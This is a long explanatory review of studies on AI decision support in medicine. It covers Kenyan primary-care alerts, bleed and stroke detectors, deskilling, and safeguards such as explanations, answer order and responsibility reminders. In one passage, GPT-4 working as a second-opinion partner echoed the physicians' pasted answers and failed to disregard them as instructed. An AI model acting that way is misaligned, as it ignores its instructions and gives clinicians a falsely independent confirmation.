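Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But errors remained common. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error.

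In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the AI tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each possible failure.

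Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

It may seem odd that failures were slightly more common with AI before adjustment and less common after it. The likely reason is that the two groups worked at different clinics. Officers without AI saw 585 of the 675 patients at one clinic, for example, while officers with AI saw 329 of the 353 at another. Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result:

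| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |

In the hypothetical example, AI reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because a larger share of the AI group attends clinic B, where failures are more common. In the real trial, the estimates suggested a benefit at 14 of the 16 clinics, though the estimate for any one clinic was very uncertain.

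### How the clinicians responded to alerts

At first, showing alerts to Penda's clinicians made little difference. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still in place. The software also ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so the researchers could compare the two groups. In the first weeks, the share was 35% to 40% in both.

Penda then fixed technical delays, coached clinicians and told them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which could have been due to chance, to 12.7%. The benefit seems to have depended on both the AI's advice and persuading clinicians to act on it.

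Ignored alerts tended to mark real problems. Physician raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment alert stayed red, compared with 34% of visits where it ended green.

In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues had experts examine 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases and unjustified in the other 716. Even if all 195 choices to follow the advice fully were unjustified, that leaves 521 unjustified choices to reject some or all of it. In this sample, under-reliance was probably a bigger problem than over-reliance.

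During the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they were not reliably visible at that stage. A young adult with chest pain also died after the software generated red alerts, but this patient was in the group without access, where the alerts were hidden from clinicians. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable, but nobody can know whether acting on the alerts would have saved either patient.

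The reviewers found no harm caused by the AI's advice in the study's 12 safety reports. However, a separate audit that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits to Penda's clinics (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Both findings can be true, because staff file a safety report only if they notice a problem. The audit also does not show how many of the 67 patients were injured.

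### Why better decisions may not improve patients' health

Reviewers in the 2026 trial were also more likely to judge decisions appropriate when clinicians had AI. The odds were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Even so, treatment failures did not clearly fall, and there are several possible explanations.

Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks, even if the clinician makes a mistake. The 2025 results imply about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 36 of those errors would have caused a treatment failure, failures would fall from 20 to 18 per 1,000. Some benefits, such as those from treating high blood pressure, also take longer than 14 days to appear.

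Better notes can also make care look better than it was. The AI prompted clinicians to record more, and the reviewers judged their decisions largely from those records. When Agweyu and colleagues checked specific actions, they found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever, the diagnosis of high blood pressure or the care of malnourished children. After adjustment, however, antibiotic spending fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

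Patients may not notice or welcome a better decision. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A patient who expects an antibiotic may be more satisfied with an unnecessary prescription than with correct advice to wait.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Under the same assumptions, a trial would need nearly 60,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, and about 240,000 for a fall to 1.8%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gives a figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair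 of eyes' to clinicians*.

That article also describes a case in which the tool probably changed a patient's life. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Cases like this and injuries from bad advice could both be too rare to affect the trial's overall result.

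OpenAI was much more involved in the first study, from 2025, than in the trial. It funded that study, helped with the analysis and reporting, selected the physician raters and employed seven of the 18 authors. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues say it had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda.

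### Brain-bleed alerts and the time to a report

An AI that moves a scan up the queue can help a patient without changing the diagnosis, but the evidence for this is mixed. Rothenberg and Smith (2024), with Cody Savage and others at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, prospectively evaluated a bleed-detection and notification system in one radiology department. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, the study covered nearly 10,000 head CTs from 2021 and used a tool from Aidoc. Radiologists were less accurate with the AI and took longer on average to report scans with bleeds. The researchers concluded more cautiously that the tool did not improve accuracy or report times.

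Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection*. They compared 283 patients from June 2020, before a teleradiology network introduced AI, with 289 from June 2021, when radiologists could see its output. Reports arrived an average of 26.6 minutes sooner in 2021. Overnight, radiologists both opened and reported scans about 26 minutes sooner.

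The alerts may not have caused all of this. Moving one patient up a queue makes others wait longer, so the alerts should mainly have helped patients with bleeds. Radiologists opened those patients' scans 31.4 minutes sooner in the AI period, though this difference was not statistically significant. Across all patients, they opened scans 13.7 minutes sooner. Since only about 12% of patients had a bleed, these averages imply that radiologists also opened scans without bleeds about 11 minutes sooner, which reordering the queue would not explain.

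Staffing, workload or the course of the pandemic could have changed between the two Junes. The AI may also have helped radiologists work faster, although false alarms were associated with slower reading at the VA. Three of the authors worked for Avicenna.AI, which makes the VA's detector.

The two studies' findings may also differ because of how the software delivered its results. In *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020) found shorter turnaround times for scans with bleeds when the AI reordered the worklist. A notification that a busy radiologist has to notice and act on might have less effect. A teleradiology network with a long overnight queue may also have more time to save than a department that already reads urgent scans quickly.

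The hospitals, software and workflows all differed, so we cannot tell these explanations apart. Even if the time savings were real, neither result shows whether patients with bleeds survived more often or had less disability. A report that arrives 26 minutes sooner helps a patient only if someone at their hospital reads it and acts on it.

### Stroke networks

Speed matters especially when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot through a catheter, a treatment called thrombectomy, but many hospitals that receive stroke patients cannot perform it. These hospitals have to recognise the blockage and send the patient to a specialist centre. If they miss the blockage, the patient may lose the chance of treatment.

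The trial evidence comes from the specialist centres in such a network. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, studied 243 patients at four stroke centres in the Houston area. The centres switched on software from Viz.AI one after another, in a largely random order. The software analysed scans for a blocked artery and alerted the stroke team on their phones, where they could also view the images and message one another.

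The time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by an adjusted 11.2 minutes (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Disability after 90 days did not clearly differ, but the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit or some harm.

Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients (31%) to 13 of 103 (13%) in the AI period, a surprisingly large drop for a saving of 11 minutes. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation for it. Patients in the AI period had somewhat fewer blockages in the internal carotid artery and fewer serious bleeds after treatment, though both differences could be due to chance. The comparison of deaths was also not adjusted for differences between the two groups.

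The detection software may not explain all of the faster treatment, because messaging and image sharing were introduced with it. *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy* used a Dutch stroke registry and linked cloud-based image sharing to treatment that began about eight minutes sooner. The comparison was observational, but it suggests that better communication alone might account for much of the gain in Houston.

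The Houston trial excluded patients transferred from other hospitals, the group most relevant to distributed care. Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues covered these patients in *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*. They used national records from 107 hospitals to evaluate Brainomix software at 26 of them. Twenty of the 26 were smaller centres, most of which could not perform thrombectomy.

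| Share of stroke patients who had thrombectomy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 26 evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Treatment was becoming more common everywhere, so the software did not necessarily cause the doubling at the evaluation hospitals. If their rate had risen by the same proportion as elsewhere, it would have reached about 3.7%. The actual rate was higher than that by about nine treatments per 1,000 patients. This difference could understate the software's effect, because 56 of the other 81 hospitals were also using stroke AI by the end. It could also overstate the effect if the evaluation hospitals had improved their services in other ways.

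At the evaluation hospitals, staff used the software for 53.6% of patients after its introduction. Of these patients, 5.9% had thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of patients whose scans staff read without AI. Nagaratnam and colleagues adjusted for age, stroke severity, arrival time and other factors, but doctors may have been more likely to use the software when they already suspected a blockage.

The transfer times in NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) have the same weakness. Patients at the smaller centres left for a specialist hospital 64 minutes sooner when staff used AI. When staff reviewed scans with AI, patients were also more likely to have little or no disability at discharge, and hospital deaths did not increase. Longer-term results would be more informative, but only 22.6% of patients had a recorded disability score at six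 months. Several authors, including the corresponding author, worked for Brainomix, although an independent evaluation body and clinical investigators carried out the analysis.

Neither study counted the patients whose blockage both the software and the clinicians missed. The Houston trial included only patients who received thrombectomy. If a doctor found a blockage that the AI had missed, the delay counted in the average, but if nobody found it, the patient was not in the trial. The English records would include such a patient among the many who did not have thrombectomy. Treatment rates could therefore rise and delays could shorten even if false reassurance caused some new misses.

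Specialists could look for such misses by rereading scans the AI did not flag. But a fair comparison would now be harder in England, because NHS England had introduced AI at every stroke centre by summer 2024.

### Could long use of AI make clinicians less skilled?

If regular use of AI weakens clinicians' own skills, it might also affect patients they diagnose without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

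Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without AI afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection may have fallen because doctors had become used to the AI's prompts and searched less carefully without them.

Critics have pointed out that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI. The study was observational, and three months is too short to show what happens after years of use. Doctors could also have been less attentive on days without AI, which would be a problem for patients even if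 the doctors had lost no skill.

In the Kenyan study, by contrast, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, although some clinicians may only have learned to write notes that did not trigger an alert. The researchers did not test the same clinicians after removing the tool. Software design could also help explain why the results differ, since AI Consult comments on what a clinician has already written, whereas the colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still looking.

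For small sites that rely on remote help, a loss of skill could matter most when the AI or the connection fails. The VA's detector returned an error on 5.5% of scans, and a radiologist had to read those without it. Suppose an AI raises detection by five percentage points when it works, and clinicians used to it detect six points fewer cases when it fails. The first figure is invented and the second comes from the Polish study, so neither is an estimate for radiology. With AI available for 94.5% of cases, detection would rise by 4.4 points overall. If a small site had AI for only half its cases, detection would fall by half a point.

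Those averages also don't show who would be harmed. A remote radiologist who became less skilled could miss more bleeds at dozens of hospitals during the same outage. At the small hospital, an emergency doctor who used to look at each head CT while waiting for the report might stop once an AI flag arrived within minutes. If the network then failed overnight, only he could see the scan, and he would be less practiced at reading head CTs than before the hospital bought the software.

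## Which safeguards reduce harmful reliance and harmful rejection?

A good safeguard helps clinicians reject wrong AI advice without making them reject right advice too. Making clinicians warier of AI in general would lead them to reject more of both. Training doesn't guarantee either result, since the physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and the planted errors still misled them. Researchers have tested explanations, whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first, and how responsibility is divided, nearly always with individuals working on simulated cases. Most safeguards designed for teams are still only recommendations.

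### Explanations

If an AI showed its reasons, clinicians might notice when those reasons were bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the likely causes. They judged two cases without AI help and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the participants also saw explanations based on the image.

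Participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The gain of about two points from explaining the biased predictions could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

The bias described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* should have been fairly easy to spot, because the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI, also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. The neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and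 a heat map.

Newer systems can explain their recommendations in writing. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to each diagnose 12 photographs of skin conditions with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by an LLM. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, and the figures in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match those in the preprint.

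Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. The difference between these two gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the type of explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the wrong predictions.

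That conclusion seems too strong, because wrong advice could not lower accuracy on cases the physicians would have misdiagnosed anyway. They saw about 380 wrong predictions in total. If they would have diagnosed 11.5% of those cases correctly without AI, the wrong advice could have turned only about 44 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also appear to have resisted the advice, since her accuracy would not change.

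The study's 623 members of the public had more accuracy to lose, because they could already tell melanomas from harmless moles 69.7% of the time. Written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong. Predictions without explanations had smaller effects, raising accuracy by 8.6 points and lowering it by 14.6. These effects matter in virtual urgent care, where the patient may read the AI's opinion before the call. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that the doctor may then have to talk the patient out of a wrong diagnosis as well as find the right one.

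Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report more directly on how often clinicians followed wrong advice. In their experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either without AI or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
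|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The last two columns cover cases in which the diagnosis and the explanation were both right or both wrong.

Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that clearly improved on working without AI, by 12.2 points (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The table gives this little support, because radiologists matched wrong advice just as often when it came with almost no explanation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Another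 analysis, which adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, still favoured it.

The ranked list is more worrying. A clinician who sees five possible diagnoses may be less likely to think of a sixth. The cases themselves could also explain some of the gap, since GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, and on at most seven of the 20 in any format.

None of these experiments establishes that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) recommends showing clinicians how reliable each piece of advice is, for instance with a confidence score or a warning that the case is unlike those the AI learned from. But a bad score could do harm. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which low, poorly calibrated confidence led people to reject even accurate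 advice.

A score can also be accurate at one hospital and wrong at another. Suppose a bleed detector gives a scan a 50% chance of showing a bleed, and this is accurate at a hospital where 20% of scans show one. At the VA's rate of 2.7%, the same scan would have only about a 10% chance, even if the detector were equally good at telling scans with bleeds from scans without them in both places.

### Who goes first

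An AI cannot influence a judgement that the clinician has already recorded. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who gave their opinion before seeing the AI's with physicians who gave it afterwards. The trial involved 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a diagnostic partner. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. The AI's opinion came first for 27 of them, while the other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference material, and could then revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare the two opinions and comment on their differences.

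Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before answering and 82% when they saw it afterward and could revise their answers, but this difference could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of that improvement may have come from answering twice. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (confidence interval 1.1 to 16), the decisions that matter most to patients.

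This doesn't show that AI should always go first, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors and the AI's answers scored close to 90%, so following it was usually sensible. Even so, when the AI went second, physicians' scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52 after they saw its opinion.

Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI answered first. This difference of 57 seconds, or about 9%, was not significant. It grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

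The physician's answer could also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent opinion included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first and 3% of the time when the AI did. The physicians who went first had pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI did not reliably disregard them as instructed. A bleed detector that receives only the scan cannot be influenced this way, but a clinic that uses a chatbot for second opinions should withhold the clinician's answer until the chatbot has given its own.

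Xu and colleagues also varied whether physicians saw the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own, and found no clear difference in final accuracy. With written explanations, however, the share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But they classed physicians as deferential only on the basis that they were never right when the AI was wrong. On a task this hard, a physician could meet that definition without following the AI at all.

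People may also cling to a first judgement. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) studied more than 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnostic task, including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy. Participants always answered before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, and under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

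Whether clinicians should record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice probably depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them. Suppose that recording a judgement first leads clinicians to reject an extra ten in every 100 wrong suggestions, but also an extra three in every 100 right ones. If the AI is right in half of 1,000 disagreements, clinicians would accept 50 fewer wrong suggestions and reject 15 more right ones. If it is right in 90% of them, clinicians would accept ten fewer wrong suggestions and reject 27 more right ones. In the earlier calculation for the VA, a flag that conflicted with the clinician's judgement was right only about once in 77 times, so answering first suits that detector better than it suits a chatbot that usually outperforms its users.

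### What a first judgement tells the next clinician

In a distributed team, a recorded first judgement also shows the second clinician whether the AI and the first clinician reached the same conclusion separately. Take the 973 flagged scans from the VA calculation, and the same invented radiologist, who on her own finds 95% of bleeds and correctly clears 99% of the other scans. Suppose that when a flag contradicts her, a second look leads her to accept eight of the ten real bleeds she had missed and 2% of the false alarms. She would then report a bleed on 225 of the flagged scans:

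| How the radiologist reached "bleed" | Reports | Real bleeds | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw it before the flag | 202 | 194 | 96% |
| She changed her mind after the flag | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| All these reports together | 225 | 202 | 90% |

From the first judgement, the emergency doctor would know that a few of the 225 reports need another opinion before he reverses a patient's blood thinners. Without it, he would see the same word in every report and could reasonably be 90% confident in each.

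Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's output should take much less time than in Everett's trial, where physicians wrote out three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. A radiologist has to read the scan anyway, and could click "bleed", "no bleed" or "unsure" before the overlay appears. At ten seconds a scan, that would take about 17 minutes in a shift of 100 scans. The breast screening service in Aberdeen has shown in live practice that readers can decide before they see the AI's output.

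### Reminding clinicians that they are responsible

Clinicians might check AI advice more carefully if they knew who would be held responsible for a mistake. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* with 96 licensed physicians on a Chinese research platform. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if it differed from the advice.

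One group received no statement about responsibility. Another read that physicians were fully responsible, and a third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. In the "dynamic" group, the software reminded physicians of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses that were right | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
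|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic reminders | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference to their accuracy. British radiologists already have much the same responsibility by law. Telling physicians that they were equally responsible left them much worse calibrated than those who were given no statement about responsibility, and may also have reduced their accuracy.

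The equal and dynamic groups both revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, but did not clearly differ from each other. Their initial accuracy was also similar, so the dynamic group presumably made better revisions. Liu and Wu do not separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong, so the improvement could have come from rejecting more wrong advice, accepting more right advice, or both. Each group had only 24 physicians, and none faced real legal consequences.

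Liu and Wu acknowledge that reminders might also lose their effect with repetition. The invented VA radiologist would disagree with the detector on about one scan in 11, mostly because of false alarms. If a reminder appeared at every disagreement, she might soon dismiss it as quickly as she dismisses the flags.

### The head CT at two in the morning

Some safeguards have to be in place before the confused 74-year-old woman arrives. The teleradiology company could run the detector on her hospital's scans for a while without showing anyone the results. The evaluations at Emory and in Esbjerg showed that **local testing** works for measuring a detector's performance, but no studies seem to have tested whether it improves clinicians' decisions.

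A small hospital would also struggle to measure the detector's accuracy alone. Suppose it performs ten head CTs a day and 2.7% of them show a bleed. It could estimate specificity to within about four points in three weeks. To estimate sensitivity to within ten points, it would need about 70 bleeds, which would take more than eight months. The company could pool scans from similar hospitals to estimate sensitivity sooner, provided it also checked each site for unusual results.

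The company could then choose a **threshold that suits the local prevalence** of bleeds. Suppose a higher threshold lowered the VA detector's sensitivity from 75.6% to 70% and raised its specificity from 92.1% to 97%. In 10,000 scans, false alarms would fall from 769 to 292, and 39% of flags would be right instead of 21%. Radiologists might take the remaining flags more seriously, but the detector would miss 15 more bleeds. A lower threshold might make sense for confused patients on blood thinners, who are more likely to have a bleed. These are only proposals, and trials of their effect on clinicians are hard to find.

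The radiologist should record her first judgement before she sees the AI's overlay. But if the AI has moved the scan to the front of the queue, she may guess that it was flagged. The hospital could make this harder to guess by also prioritising patients with worrying symptoms, whatever the AI finds. That would also move this patient up the queue even if the AI missed her bleed.

Her report could then label the AI's contribution. Researchers have tested labels only indirectly, but the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues suggests that "AI-assisted" alone would do little to protect the emergency doctor. "Small bleed, seen before AI result" or "small bleed, reported after AI flag" would be more useful, though neither wording appears to have been tested.

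If the people involved disagree, a named person should decide. Breast screening programmes already use a third reader this way, but studies of such an arrangement for an AI, a remote radiologist and an emergency doctor are hard to find. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second human opinion when AI advice significantly changes a clinician's first assessment. This would take far less work than reviewing every disagreement. In the invented example, the radiologist changes her mind to "bleed" on 23 of 10,000 scans, so a company that reads 200 scans a day would need a review about once every two days. It would also need to review bleeds she first saw and then dismissed because the AI had not flagged them.

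The reviewer could be an on-call neuroradiologist, who should look at the scan before hearing either opinion. The emergency doctor must be able to call the reviewer directly, because he might see the woman get worse after both the AI and the radiologist have cleared her scan. The hospital should also decide in advance what to do while waiting for the review, such as keeping her under observation.

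The larger hospital's repeat scan two days later could give the radiologist and the company **outcome feedback**. The closest live test is Penda's coaching of clinicians in Kenya, but that coaching was about alerts rather than patient outcomes, and it coincided with technical fixes. In Choudhury and colleagues' study of nurses and physicians, learning the right answer after each case did not seem to help participants spot the next error. It is unknown whether outcome feedback would help teleradiologists judge AI advice better.

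A **one-click error button** could make mistakes easier to report, including to outside bodies such as ECRI's reporting network, but its effect on reliance is also untested. The button should automatically attach the scan, the AI output, the software version and the relevant times, so that radiologists do not have to look them up. It should also separate missed bleeds from false alarms, because hundreds of reports of calcifications flagged as bleeds could otherwise hide the few reports of missed bleeds.

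The button would not help if only the radiologist had it, because when she and the AI both miss the bleed, the doctor who eventually finds it works at the larger hospital and does not use the detector. A link in the original radiology report would let that doctor report the miss even without knowing that AI was involved.
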